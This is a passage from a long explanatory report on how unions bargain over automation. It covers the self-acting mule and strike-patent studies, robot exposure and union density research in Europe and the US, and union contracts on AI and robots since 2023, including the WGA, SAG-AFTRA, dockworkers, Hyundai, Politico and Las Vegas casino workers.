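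The wage figures don't fit the simple objection to unions either. *The Political Economy of Innovation in the Industrial Revolution* (Aurich and Dittmar, 2023) finds no rise in spinners' wages before Roberts's invention. If the owners wanted the machine because of the union, the reason was probably its strikes rather than wages. In the earlier example, if the 100 workers accept $22 an hour but the employer expects strikes to cost another $3 for each hour worked, or $600,000 a year, their labor costs $25 an hour and the $24 machine is cheaper. The threat of strikes helps a union win a good contract, but it also gives the employer a reason to depend less on the union's members.

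Skilled men kept working in spinning after the self-acting mule was introduced, but the machine brought in lower-paid jobs, and wages on the old hand mules fell. An employer can therefore benefit from a machine it hasn't bought, because the threat of buying it weakens the union.

Aurich and Dittmar also tested whether the mule was a typical case. They collected more than 500 reports of strikes from The Times between 1790 and 1849 and compared them with patents in the same industry and year. Each extra report was associated with 1.2 percent more patents across all industries and 2.3 percent more in textiles. The link in textiles grew stronger after Parliament legalised unions in 1824, and it held when they controlled for wages and output. Textile patents shifted towards tasks where workers had not been organised.

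Newspapers report only the strikes they find newsworthy, and something else, such as a general mood of conflict in an industry, could have led to both strikes and patents. Patenting a machine also doesn't mean it will be used, as Roberts found. And employers were saving labour in spinning even without a crisis like the 1824 strike. Maw, Solar and colleagues (2022), in *After the great inventions*, used 1,465 newspaper advertisements to trace spinning machines from 1780 to 1835, and found that they became larger and faster and needed fewer workers. The 1824 strike probably explains why Roberts took up the problem when he did, but it is much weaker evidence that spinners would have kept their old jobs if they had never struck.

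### Why deals that suit both sides still fail

Even when the firm and its workers would both gain from a deal, they may not make one, because often neither can trust the other to keep it. An employer that buys the $15 machine and promises $2.5 million a year to its former workers has little reason to keep paying once they can no longer strike. Labour arbitration can enforce the promise while the contract lasts, but contracts run out and firms go bankrupt. The workers could ask for the money in advance, but for people ten years from retirement that would be $20 million to $30 million, before any discount for early payment, and the firm may not be able to borrow it. The employer also has reason to doubt the union's promises. If the union accepts $22 to keep the machine out, it can demand $30 again at the next renewal, and an employer that expects this may prefer to automate now.

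The employer also knows more than the union about what the machine costs. Suppose the union thinks $24 and $32 an hour are equally likely. If it holds out for a wage of $30, its members have a 50% chance of keeping their whole premium of $2.0 million a year and otherwise lose it, for an average of $1.0 million. If it accepts a wage of $24, they are sure of $800,000. A union that cares only about the average will hold out, and half the time the employer will automate even though both sides would have preferred a wage of $22. The employer can say that the machine costs $24, but it would say the same if the cost were $32, so the union has no reason to believe it without seeing the supplier's price or the accounts.

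Some of the workers affected may have little or no say. Suppose the $24 machine can do only the jobs of the 30 newest workers. If everyone must earn the same wage, saving those jobs would mean cutting it to $24 or less, which would cost each of the other 70 workers at least $12,000 a year. The 70 can easily outvote the 30. Paying only the newest workers less would also save the jobs, but unions often dislike two rates for the same work because they give the employer a reason to replace higher-paid workers with lower-paid ones.

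People outside the union, like the glass-bottle blowers' young helpers, have no vote. A deal between an employer and a union that includes generous severance can also make things harder for workers at other firms, who must compete with the newly displaced for retraining. In Levy Yeyati's model, one more displaced worker at the peak of the slower transition costs the others in the queue a combined 1.29 years of average earnings. At $40,000 a year, that would be about $5 million for the 100 workers in the example, or five years of what the firm and its workers together gain from the $15 machine. Neither side has a reason to count this cost when they negotiate, and some economists conclude that governments should slow automation.

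## What do the statistics show about unions, automation and jobs?

Nearly every study of unions and automation has trouble showing whether unions lead employers to automate. Unions have long been strongest in manufacturing and in large workplaces, where employers have also installed most of their industrial robots. Car factories, for example, have strong unions and many robots, while cafés have few of either, but car makers would want robots with or without a union.

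Automation can also weaken unions. If robots eliminate union members' jobs, an industry that automated early will have a weak union later. A researcher who looked only at the later years might conclude that weak unions encourage automation.

The simplest remedy is to compare workplaces of the same size in the same industry and country, but this accounts only for recorded differences. A well-run firm might have both a contented union and modern equipment for reasons missing from the survey data. A better remedy is to use an outside influence on union strength or robot numbers, as Caprettini and Voth did with soil and threshing machines. Such opportunities are rare and often cover only a narrow group of firms.

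### Do unionised workplaces automate more?

In Europe, workplaces with a union or works council are slightly more likely to use advanced technology. *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) used a 2019 survey of managers at more than 20,000 workplaces across the European Union. About a quarter of the workplaces had a union, works council or similar body. After allowing for country, industry, size and age, these workplaces were 1.4 percentage points more likely to use robots and 3.8 points more likely to use software that analyses data to improve production or services. Only about 7 percent of all the workplaces had robots, so the 1.4-point difference is about a fifth of the overall rate.

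High union pay doesn't seem to explain the link, because Belloc and colleagues found that it was strongest in countries with highly centralised wage-setting, where workplace representatives have little say over pay. A history of strikes didn't explain it either. The explanation was how much influence the representatives had over training, working hours and the organisation of work, and how much information managers shared. Representatives may therefore make new technology easier to introduce. But the survey covers only one point in time, so firms may have involved their representatives more because they were already modernising.

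Italian law allowed a better test because only workers in firms with more than 15 employees have a right to set up a representative body. Firms just above and just below the cut-off should otherwise be much alike. Belloc and colleagues found that representation made firms 6 percentage points more likely to acquire advanced digital tools and had no clear effect on robots. Firms above the cut-off also reported more training and more changes to their production process, but their hiring and departures were no different. The results varied with the type of technology and the statistical method, and findings from firms with about 15 employees may not apply to a car maker.

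German works councils seem to have reduced the use of digital technology in general but increased it in plants where many people did physically demanding jobs, according to a study by Genz and colleagues (2019) that Belloc and colleagues summarise. Similarly, the link between employee representation and robots in the European survey came mainly from industries with a lot of unpleasant, heavy work. Employee representatives apparently welcome machines for jobs that few people like doing.

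Older research on ordinary investment, such as in buildings and machinery, is just as mixed. Belloc and colleagues list several studies in which unionised firms invested less, especially in industries where equipment is hard to resell, as one would expect from the hold-up problem. Other studies they list found no sign of hold-up. In one of these, giving workers seats on the company's board raised investment and had no effect on wages.

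Unions may also affect the kind of innovation a firm chooses, which robot counts don't measure. Bryson and Dale-Olsen started from a model in which unions prefer new products to labour-saving ways of making the old ones. Using workplace surveys from Britain and Norway, they found that local bargaining led to new products, alone or together with new technology.

The best evidence that union pay reduces demand for replaceable workers comes from Norway. In *Trade Unions and the Process of Technological Change* (2023), Kostøl and Svarstad used records of every workplace in the country from 2000 to 2014. They classed workers as routine or non-routine by how likely automation was to replace them. Norway changed the tax rules for union members in those years, which altered union membership for reasons unrelated to any one firm's machines. The study found that unions raised routine workers' pay relative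 to other workers', and that employers then wanted relatively fewer routine workers. Economists predict this effect when a union bargains only over pay.

But Norwegian unions also influenced how many routine workers firms employed at a given wage, so some unions were probably bargaining over jobs too. *Trade unions contribute to technological change in the workplace*, a summary from the Norwegian research institute Fafo, concludes that narrower pay gaps speed up technological change. However, the study tracked occupations, not machines, and a firm can also reduce its routine staff by buying in services.

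Strikes may encourage automation more than pay does. Belloc and colleagues cite Presidente (2020), who found that industries with more strikes later adopted more robots. Their own survey doesn't show this pattern in individual workplaces, and the two results are hard to reconcile. Perhaps they differ because a strike at one firm persuades others in the industry to automate, as the spinners' strike of 1824 worried mill owners in general. Overall, unions don't appear to keep technology out, and any increase in automation they cause is small or limited to certain conditions.

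### Who keeps a job when robots arrive?

German manufacturing workers mostly kept their jobs when manufacturers adopted robots, and most of the harm fell on young people looking for their first job. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues established this from administrative records in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021). An earlier version, *Adjusting to Robots* (Dauth, Suedekum and Woessner, 2018), covers 1994 to 2014.

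Nobody had counted the robots in each German region, so they estimated each region's exposure from its industries. For every industry, this method multiplies the share of the region's workers in that industry by the number of robots the industry added per worker nationally, and then adds up the results:

exposure = Σ (industry's share of the region's workers) × (robots added per worker in that industry).

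Suppose a tenth of a region's workers made cars, and car makers across the country added 50 robots per 1,000 workers. The car industry then contributes 5 robots per 1,000 workers to the region's exposure. Because the industry shares date from before most of the robots arrived, the figure doesn't depend on how local employers or unions reacted to them.

Regions exposed to robots lost manufacturing jobs but gained as many in services. Workers already in the factories became more likely to stay with their employer, often by taking on new tasks in the same plant. The German researchers examined unions in a smaller part of their study. *Robots and Unions* (Haapanala, Marx and Parolin, 2022) reports their finding that workers exposed to robots were twice as likely to stay with their employer in regions with stronger unions. Those regions may also have had the most successful exporters, which could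 afford to keep their staff anyway.

A later German study, *Organized Labor Versus Robots* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025), linked workers' records to data on which plants installed robots, which avoids having to guess where the robots went. When robots arrived, workers in plants with a works council were less likely to leave than workers in plants without one. The main weakness is that workers choose whether to set up a council, and they may do so more often in stable plants where people expect to stay. Findeisen and colleagues also point out that firms value their existing staff more when replacements are hard to find. A council's protection should therefore matter most when unemployment is high.

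Both German studies measure what happens to workers already in their jobs. Haapanala and colleagues looked at everyone, using labour force surveys from 27 European countries and the United States between 1998 and 2019. They grouped people by age, sex and education and tracked each group's share of jobs in industry as robots spread. Where unions were strong, the share fell for young people and those with little schooling, changed little for older workers, and rose for graduates. In countries with rapid robot growth, the predicted share of under-35s working in industry was almost twice as high where unions were weak as where they were strong.

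Some of this was convergence between strong-union and weak-union countries. When robots were spreading slowly, about 21 percent of the least educated worked in industry in strong-union countries, compared with 16 percent in weak-union countries. When robots were spreading rapidly, the share was 18 or 19 percent in both groups.

The other results raise doubts about causation. One extra robot per thousand workers was associated with a fall of 2.26 percentage points in the unemployment rate. That is roughly 23 fewer unemployed people per robot, far too many for the robot to be the cause. More likely, firms buy robots when business is good, and unemployment falls for the same reason. Union strength was also a single average for each country, so its apparent effect could easily reflect any other difference between countries such as Sweden and Poland. The comparison between age groups within a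 country is more convincing than the totals, because a boom should help both young and old, though not necessarily equally.

The unemployment figures were more favorable to unions. In countries with strong unions, the rate for the least educated hardly changed as robots spread. In countries with weak unions, it started higher and fell to about the same level. So young people kept out of factories didn't generally end up unemployed. Haapanala and colleagues note that the German research suggests many of them stayed in education longer, which might leave them better off in the end.

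American evidence shows the same pattern by age and a worse result for unions on total jobs. Huetsch compared local labour markets in the United States since 1980. Where the workers exposed to automation were more unionised, young workers' pay and employment fell further behind those of older workers, and total employment fell faster. Huetsch's explanation is that unions make layoffs expensive, so a firm that expects to automate in a few years stops hiring early to have fewer people to lay off later. In Huetsch's model, unions reduce older workers' losses from automation by up to 4 percent of their lifetime consumption and increase the losses of those entering the trade.

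Heavily unionised American areas were often old industrial districts that were also losing work to imports and to other parts of the country. Unless the comparison fully accounts for this, it will overstate the job losses due to unions. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it means a guarantee against layoffs can reduce employment before employers install any machines.

One result suggests that unions may help workers in insecure jobs. Lewandowski and Szymczak (2024), in *Automation, Trade Unions and Atypical Employment*, studied 13 EU countries from 2006 to 2018. Robots increased the share of people in part-time and temporary jobs who would have preferred full-time or permanent work, but the increase was smaller where more workers belonged to unions. Laws against dismissal made no difference to this increase. Unions could have turned bad jobs into good ones, or the people who would have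 taken the bad jobs could have gone unhired, which would fit with the job losses that Haapanala and colleagues found among young people.

Employers and unions made a similar trade in the attrition deals with New York's printers and the West Coast dockworkers, protecting current workers while reducing hiring. The statistics suggest that strong unions commonly achieve this, whether or not a contract requires it.

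### Does automation weaken unions?

Robots seem to reduce union density, the share of employees who are union members, mainly by moving jobs out of unionised industries. The main evidence is *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues, 2025), which covers 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018.

The researchers first had to estimate how many union members each region had, because most European countries publish only a national figure. They used a large European survey to estimate how likely different types of people were to be members, such as women in their thirties who work as doctors in Paris. They then used census data to count how many people of each type lived in a region and added up the results. The estimates closely matched official regional figures in Norway and Finland, which the researchers hadn't used in their calculations.

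Union density fell by an average of about 3.8 percentage points per decade, and it fell more in regions with greater exposure to robots. A typical increase in exposure (one standard deviation) lowered density by less than 0.2 of a percentage point. This small effect equals about 34 percent of a standard deviation in density because density varies very little once the calculation has removed permanent differences between regions and each country's overall trend. Because the method removes national trends, it can't show how much of Europe's overall decline in union membership robots caused.

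Strong unions might encourage firms to buy robots, which would hide some of the damage that robots do to unions. To avoid this problem, Agnolin and colleagues predicted robot adoption from worldwide progress in computing. They assumed that cheaper computers and faster chips increased adoption most in industries where robots could replace many jobs, whatever the local unions did. The estimated effect of robots on unions was then about two and a half times as large as in an ordinary regression. They think strong unions may explain the gap, though imprecise robot data would produce a similar one. Cheaper computing also helped firms adopt other technology and manage factories abroad, so some of the effect may not come from robots.

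They found no clear sign that union density fell within the industries that adopted robots. One reason may be that firms cut jobs by hiring fewer people. Existing workers are more likely than new recruits to be union members, so a factory that shrinks this way can keep the same union density or even increase it. But the estimate from the method that uses progress in computing is very imprecise. For a typical increase in robots, it is compatible with anything from a fall in density of about one percentage point to a rise of the same size, so it can't rule out an effect larger than the one they found for regions.

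The effect on unions depends on where displaced workers go as well as which jobs they leave. Employment in Europe shifted towards industries such as logistics and personal care, where unions are weaker and find it harder to recruit. By contrast, Ahlquist and Downey (2023), cited by Agnolin and colleagues, found that imports from China slightly reduced union membership in American manufacturing but increased it in other sectors such as healthcare and education.

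*Financialization, technological change and trade union decline* reports that automating routine work lowered union density in 21 rich countries between 1970 and 2010. With national figures like these, it is hard to separate the effect of technology from the effects of other changes in those decades, such as freer trade and laws that weakened unions.

Balcazar's *Unions and robots* found lower union membership in US congressional districts with more robots. Representatives from those districts were also less responsive to unions, particularly on help for workers hurt by international competition. Agnolin found that areas more exposed to automation had fewer political candidates from the occupations it affects most. These findings matter for both bargaining and blocking, because a weaker labour movement is less likely to win either a good contract or a law that bans a machine.

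The American results rest on weak data, however. The government's household survey is too small to measure union membership below the state level, so researchers have used the membership figures that unions file with the Department of Labor. Ahlquist and Thai (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, checked these figures and found them unreliable for small areas. Researchers normally count all of a union's members at its office address. One healthcare union covers six states and the District of Columbia, but this method places all 400,000 of its members in New York. In some areas, the method gives a union density above 100 percent. When Ahlquist and Thai repeated a standard test of how Chinese imports affected unions, changing the measure of density was enough to reverse the result.

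They list Balcazar's work among the studies that use the filings, but they didn't retest it. It may well hold up, but its exact numbers aren't safe to rely on until someone does.

### Bargaining compared with blocking

These studies compare strong unions with weak ones, not bargaining with blocking. Union density doesn't show whether a union uses its strength to bargain over a technology or to block it. The Chicago stonecutters, for example, would have had much the same density in 1899, when they banned the planer, as in the years when they bargained over it.

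Studies that start when a machine arrives are even less suited to the question. Findeisen and colleagues follow workers through the installation of robots, so their estimate would leave out any plant whose works council had kept robots out, whether that saved jobs or the plant later closed.

A fair test would compare many similar workplaces, some with a ban and others with a negotiated contract, where the reason for the difference was unrelated to the workplaces' prospects. Complete bans are rare and usually short-lived, so a large enough sample may not exist.

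The nearest substitute is a comparison of cases. Parker (2022), in *Unions and the Political Economy of Automation*, contrasts New York's newspaper printers, who resisted automation, with a union that accepted it. Parker emphasises that the printers' union represented a single occupation. When a machine threatens everyone in a union, no member stands to gain from accepting it. This helps explain why unions choose differently, but it also makes their results hard to compare, because the unions most likely to block a machine are those with the most to lose from it.

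### Do the findings apply to generative AI?

Most of these studies are about industrial robots, and their data generally end by 2019. Even *Mitigating the impact of robotisation on the European labour markets* (May 2026), a study of 24.5 million workers, uses data only up to 2018. Research on generative AI and unions has barely started. Agnolin and Gonzalez Rostani, in *When Technology Manages*, write that the consequences of AI and digital technologies for unions "remain poorly understood".

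*Künstliche Intelligenz in deutschen Betrieben* (Friedrich and Kagerl, 2026) found that the share of German workplaces using generative AI rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 24 percent in 2025. Large workplaces used it most. Unions also tend to be strongest in large workplaces, so a simple comparison would again show more use of new technology where workers are organised.

A survey of German companies by the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin suggests that employees' acceptance of AI often depends on whether the works council was involved, according to heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation*. This is useful to employers who want staff to use the software, but acceptance doesn't show whether those staff keep their jobs. *Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (2026) compares works councils' efforts to influence AI tools at three German technology companies. These cases can show what a council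 might try, but three are too few to show how often such efforts succeed.

*Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to assess 18,797 work tasks in 124 economies. It estimated that physical work made up only about a quarter of the tasks that automation could affect in rich countries. AI was central to more than 70 percent of all the tasks that automation could affect in those countries, but it mattered less for physical work than for handling information, making judgements and planning. The scores are a model's estimates of what is feasible, and firms may act differently, but the scores were consistent with actual use of robots and chatbots. If they are roughly right, the robot studies provide little direct evidence about most of the jobs now at risk.

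Software doesn't necessarily have the same effects as robots, even in the same countries. Lewandowski and Szymczak tested both and found no reliable effect of software and databases on the share of people in part-time and temporary jobs. Their data predate chatbots, so the effects of generative AI could differ from both.

The finding most likely to apply to AI is that strong unions protect existing workers, so the harm falls on newcomers. This pattern depends on how hard it is to dismiss people, which is much the same whether a robot or a chatbot would replace them. The Norwegian study also supports applying the findings to offices, because it covered all workplaces and sorted workers by how replaceable they were rather than by whether they worked in a factory.

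Current workers may not do as well as German factory workers did. Those workers kept their jobs partly by taking on new tasks in the same plant, over about twenty years. An office worker can do the same only if there are other tasks that the software can't do and doesn't learn first. Attrition may also be too slow. If 5 percent of staff leave each year, an employer that stops replacing them needs more than thirteen years to halve its workforce. A company that can automate half its work in two years may lay people off rather than wait.

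The hold-up problem should matter less with AI. A firm that buys a robot can't easily get its money back, which gives the union something to bargain over, but AI software rented by the month can be cancelled. So fear of union demands is less likely to put the firm off trying AI, and the union may find it harder to claim a share of the gains.

Employees can also bring AI into the workplace themselves, which factory workers could not do with welding robots. More than half of German employees already use AI at work, mostly without their employer having introduced it, according to ZEW's *Employees Use AI*. A works council that has to approve new systems has no chance to do so when employees use AI on their phones. Before the union has anything to negotiate about, employees who save time this way may also show their employer which parts of their jobs it no longer needs to pay for.

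Robots lowered union density in Europe by removing jobs from heavily unionised factories, but AI could raise it. Many office workers, especially in American private companies, have never had a union. If AI displaces them and they find work in hospitals or schools, where unions are more common, a larger share of workers might end up in unions, even though the unions did nothing to protect the jobs that disappeared.

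## What have unions won on AI and robots since 2023?

There are few statistics yet on unions and generative AI, so the best evidence comes from the contracts unions have signed since 2023. Unions have won notice, consultation, pay and some limits on how employers use AI, and dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts kept a ban on full automation. But unions that wanted a say over whether employers adopted AI or robots at all mostly settled for less. Nobody has yet shown that any of these contracts saved jobs.

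### Writers and their scripts

The Writers Guild of America, the union for film and television writers, went on strike on May 2, 2023. Much of the dispute was about pay, but the guild also wanted to stop studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts, treating AI output as source material, and training AI on its members' work. The guild said the studios rejected all of this and offered an annual meeting about new technology instead. The strike lasted 148 days.

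The argument over source material was about money. A writer who adapts a novel or rewrites someone else's draft usually earns less than the author of an original script and may have to share the credit. If AI output counted as source material, a studio could generate a rough script and hire a writer to fix it at the lower rate. Under the 2023 contract, AI output doesn't count, so the writer gets the pay and credit of an original author. The studio must also tell writers when it gives them AI-generated material, and it can't require them to use AI.

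These terms make it less profitable to replace part of a writer's job, but they still leave studios a lot of freedom. A studio may generate as many scripts and outlines as it likes for its own purposes. The terms don't plainly stop it from filming a script that no human wrote, though it would have trouble copyrighting one. On AI training, the guild won only an acknowledgement that it could still argue the practice broke the contract or the law.

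In 2026 the writers' guild agreed to a new contract without a strike and made a small gain on AI training. According to Screen Daily, studios must now give the guild written notice if they license writers' work to train generative AI. The guild can then ask to discuss the license and payment for the writers, but it can't refuse permission, and the studios haven't promised to pay anything. The rule might not apply when a studio trains its own model, because the studio may not be licensing the scripts to anyone. The contract also doesn't cover AI companies that copy scripts without a license.

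Writers had more pressing worries than AI in 2026. Their health plan was short of money, partly because there was less work and more of them were relying on extended coverage. The WGA (2026) announcement lists a projected $280 million in new funding for the plan and minimum pay increases totalling 10.5 percent, but no AI terms. About 90 percent of those voting approved the contract, though only 4,738 of more than 11,000 members voted, compared with about 9,000 in 2023.

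### Actors, replicas and synthetic performers

SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, struck for 118 days in 2023. It feared that studios would scan actors once and reuse their likenesses indefinitely. The contract that ended the strike requires a studio to get an actor's consent before making a digital replica, and to give a reasonably specific description of how it will use the replica. If the actor is employed on the film, the studio must also pay them for the days of work the replica saves.

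Unlike a replica, which copies a real person, a synthetic performer is a character that AI generates without copying any particular actor, so there is nobody to ask for consent or to pay. For synthetic performers, the 2023 contract gave the union only notice and a chance to bargain. The issue became less hypothetical in September 2025, when the maker of Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress", said talent agents were interested in the character.

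The union began talks on a new contract in February 2026 and reached a deal on May 2, again without a strike. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* describes a memorandum that states a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and in which producers say they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it would bring "significant additional value" to the film.

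A statement of intent is weaker than a prohibition, but *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* describes the term as a rule under which producers may use AI performers only if those performers add that value compared with a live actor or the actor's digital replica. The union expects the wording and an arbitration provision to limit synthetic performers to a few unusual cases. Some members think the wording will hardly constrain the studios.

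The clause's effect depends largely on what an arbitrator would accept as value. Suppose a studio wants a synthetic performer to play a shopkeeper with four lines because it would be cheaper than hiring an actor. The union would have a good case, since the saving adds nothing obvious to the film. The studio would have a stronger case if the role called for a character who ages from six to ninety in one continuous shot. Even then, the union could reply that a replica of a real actor, who would be paid, would work just as well. Nobody has yet tested the clause, and studios may find it easier to satisfy as AI improves.

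The contract also forbids studios from replacing performers with their digital replicas during a strike. This could matter more than the rule on synthetic performers, because the theatre musicians and New York's printers lost most of their leverage once employers could carry on without them. But as TheWrap describes it, the ban covers only replicas, so it is unclear whether a studio could use synthetic performers to keep filming through a strike. Another new term requires a studio to have an "articulable business reason" before it scans anyone, but almost any studio could think of one.

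Hollywood's employers wanted a longer period without strikes, and the union agreed to a contract that runs for four years instead of the usual three, until June 30, 2030. If studios start using synthetic performers before then, they must notify the union and bargain, but the union can't strike over the issue. Some members thought four years was too long a commitment while AI was changing so quickly.

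The pay terms were also more modest than in 2023. Raises of 3 percent a year add up to about 12.6 percent over four years, while the 2023 contract raised minimum pay by about 15.2 percent over three. Still, the actors didn't have to give up months of income to get the new deal. The 2023 strikes probably helped them get it, because the studios were keen to avoid another one.

Screen Daily reports that 91.4 percent of voters approved the contract, on a turnout of 19.3 percent, so fewer than one in five eligible members voted for it. It's hard to read this as strong support for the AI terms in particular, though it doesn't show that the rest were unhappy.

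### The ports' ban on full automation

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts went further than Hollywood's unions and tried to keep some of the technology out. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), already had a ban on fully automated terminals and equipment in its previous contract. In 2024 it wanted to keep out semi-automated equipment as well. A semi-automated crane does part of the work, and a person does the rest or steps in when something goes wrong.

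About 45,000 dockworkers struck for three days that October. They returned to work after employers agreed to a 62 percent raise over six years, which would take the top hourly rate from $39 to $63. Wiseman (2025) reported in *U.S. longshoremen have reached a tentative agreement with ports and shippers* that this truce depended on the two sides settling the automation question by January 15. The union had a lot of leverage, since economists expected a strike to start damaging the economy if it lasted much more than a week. Donald Trump, then president-elect, also supported the union, posting in December that the savings from automating ports were not worth the harm to workers.

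The sides settled a week before the deadline. The new contract bans fully automated terminals and equipment, defined as those "devoid of human interaction", according to Supply Chain Dive (2025). Employers must also talk to the union much further in advance of buying software, hardware or equipment. Nearly 99 percent of those voting approved the contract.

The ILA's *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen's Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports* (2025) describes the result as "full protections against automation". That is too generous, because a yard crane that stacks containers by itself while someone at a desk watches several such cranes is arguably not devoid of human interaction. In a joint statement with the union, the employers said the deal let the ports modernise.

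Wiseman cites an anonymous source familiar with the talks, who said that ports would get more freedom to introduce new technology but would have to hire workers when they did. If that's right, a port that had to add workers along with a new crane couldn't save much on payroll, so it would mainly buy cranes that let it handle more cargo. But ports could still need fewer workers per container, and the workforce could shrink later if trade stopped growing.

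So the union kept a ban it already had and failed to extend it to semi-automated equipment. The ban, which lasts until September 30, 2030, is still the strongest restriction on technology in any of these contracts, because employers can't pay for an exemption. Melissa Atkins, an employment lawyer quoted by Supply Chain Dive, expects automation to be disputed in every future negotiation.

Port operators and shipping lines argue that American ports are falling behind more automated ones such as Rotterdam and Singapore. If the ban widens that gap, importers and their customers will bear part of the cost, along with part of the pay rise. The size of that cost depends on how much cheaper a fully automated terminal would be, which can't be determined from the settlement.

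### Hyundai's humanoid robots

The Hyundai union's formal demand in the 2026 talks was milder than the veto it had called for in January. The union wanted Hyundai to guarantee jobs and working conditions and to accept a duty to consult it before introducing AI or robots, according to *현대차 노사, 하계휴가 이후 협상 재개…8월 제시안이 임단협 분수령* (설, 2026). The company would still have made the final decision, but a firm job guarantee would have removed much of the reason to replace workers with robots.

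Hyundai resisted even this at first. According to 헤럴드경제's *Hyundai Motor's 8th wage talks*, the company said that existing laws on personal data and AI were sufficient, and that it was too early to predict how AI would affect employment. The union also wanted a fixed monthly salary. Production workers earn much of their money by the hour, so robots could cut their income by reducing overtime and night shifts even if nobody lost a job. In July the two sides agreed to commission a joint study of a fixed salary.

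The strikes may have had little to do with the terms on consultation. On July 6, 이데일리's *현대차 노사 '미래 협약'…AI·배터리·공장 운영까지 노조와 협의한다* (2026) reported that the sides were already close to a special agreement to consult on AI, batteries and the running of electric-car plants. The first partial strike began a week later. But Lee names new technology as one of the main issues that held up the final deal. Perhaps the job guarantee was harder to agree on than consultation.

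Hyundai's union struck for a total of 60 hours, including its first full-day strike in ten years, but no veto has been reported in the settlement. The two sides agreed to discuss employment matters when the company rolls out new businesses, according to Reuters, which saw the agreement (*Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes*, AsiaOne, 2026). In a statement, Hyundai promises to "transparently share information on new projects" and to respond jointly to changes in the industry. The company also says that both sides consider robotics and physical AI (AI that controls machines) essential to its survival.

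The union made a real concession by agreeing that robots are essential, because it will find it harder to argue later that none should be brought in. It can still argue about how many, where and on what terms. It may do so soon, because the two sides postponed a dispute about regular bonuses to another round of bargaining in 2027.

The union was also bargaining over robots that Hyundai had not yet deployed. Hyundai plans to use Atlas first at its plant in the US state of Georgia, from 2028, and the Korean union doesn't represent the workers there. In July, Ahn (2026) reported that Hyundai hadn't yet decided whether to put humanoid robots in its Korean plants. This helps explain the vague wording, since neither side knew which jobs would be at stake. It also means that the promise to discuss employment hasn't yet been tested in practice.

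The most concrete protection for jobs is Hyundai's promise to hire 500 production workers, 200 in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028. 권 and 황 describe the settlement as trading job security for a faster change to automated production. But the hiring doesn't guarantee that total employment won't fall. World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers’ union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026), a hostile account from the far left, says Hyundai has cut nearly 10,000 jobs over the past decade. If that figure is right and the cuts continue at the same pace, Hyundai will cut about 2,000 more jobs in two years, and the new hires will replace a quarter of them.

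*현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의…파업·진통 딛고 '맞손'* (홍, 2026) reports that Hyundai will also rebuild parts of its Korean factories and move large numbers of workers between them. The company may therefore have needed some of the 500 hires anyway. Nobody has published an estimate of how many people it would have hired without the deal.

The strikes got clearer results on pay. In early August Hyundai was offering a monthly raise of 89,000 won and a bonus of 350 percent of monthly base pay plus 10 million won. It eventually agreed to a monthly raise of 100,000 won and a bonus of 400 percent plus 12.7 million won. For a typical worker, the improvement was worth about 4 million won, or $2,900, in the first year. Hyundai also dropped ten legal claims against the union, worth 21.17 billion won, but refused to reinstate dismissed members, according to The Korea Daily's *Hyundai Motor and Union Reach Tentative Wage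 Agreement After 111 Days* (2026).

Workers at Kia, Hyundai's sister company, got the same monthly raise without striking (The Korea Times, *Kia union approves wage deal, marking 6th straight year without strike*, 2026). Their cash bonuses also total 400 percent plus 12.7 million won, and they signed an agreement to respond jointly to changes in the industry. The Hyundai strikes probably helped Kia's workers too, because Kia settled on the same day as Hyundai and one day before its own workers were due to strike. The reported terms at Kia don't include a promise to hire, so that may be something only the Hyundai union won.

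Hyundai's workers approved the deal on August 31 with 61.55 percent of the vote (Choi, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union approves tentative wage agreement, with 61.55% in favor*). The 19,183 votes in favor came from just over 48 percent of all members, while almost 87 percent had voted to strike in June. The drop shows some disappointment, but the ballot covered the whole package, so we can't tell from it how many members objected to the terms on robots.

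### Politico's two AI tools

Journalists at Politico, the American political news company, have tested their AI clause in arbitration. Their union contract requires the company to give 60 days' notice and a chance to bargain before it introduces AI that would materially affect their work. When Politico uses AI to gather news, the contract also requires it to have human oversight and follow the company's editorial standards.

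Politico launched two tools without giving that notice. One summarized political events live, including the 2024 Democratic convention, and the other wrote policy reports on request for paying subscribers. The union filed a grievance. The company argued that the rules for journalism didn't apply to the report tool because it was a product built outside the newsroom. In November 2025 the arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract, and Politico withdrew the tools in May 2026.

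The ruling matters to other unions because it shows that a fairly modest clause can get a working AI product removed. A notice clause by itself is one of the weaker demands a union can make, and Politico's contract never gave the journalists a veto. But an employer that ignores a duty to give notice can end up worse off than one that gives notice, bargains for two months and launches the product anyway.

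Enforcement was slow, however. The live summaries appeared in the summer of 2024, about 21 months before the withdrawal, and subscribers could use the report tool for more than a year. An AI tool can be out of date by then. If every breach takes that long to correct, some employers may decide it's cheaper to launch a tool first and argue with the union later.

The union objected to the missing notice and to AI output that fell short of the standards its members had to meet, not to layoffs, and no journalist is known to have lost a job to either tool. The ruling gave the journalists some control over their work and the company's reputation, which they plainly cared about. But Politico could presumably still launch something similar if it gives 60 days' notice, bargains in good faith and puts editors in charge of checking the output.

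### Severance for hotel and casino workers

UNITE HERE, the main union for hotel and casino workers in the United States and Canada, has focused on what happens when technology eliminates a job. Members of its Las Vegas affiliate, the Culinary Union, voted heavily in favor of a strike, but the union reached new five-year contracts with the largest casino companies in November 2023, just before the strike deadline.

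The contracts require notice before a company brings in technology that would affect jobs, and training for workers whose jobs change. A worker displaced by technology can take severance of $2,000 for each year of service or try for another position in the company. The union also won some protection against tracking. This is useful to hotel housekeepers, who may keep their jobs but have an app decide which room they clean next and record how long they take.

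The severance pays a worker with ten years' service $20,000. At the imaginary firm whose 100 workers earned $30 an hour and could earn $20 elsewhere, that would cover each worker's lost wages for one year. If all 100 had ten years' service, the firm would pay $2 million. It would recover that in 20 months if the machine saved $1.2 million a year, or in eight months if it saved $3 million a year.

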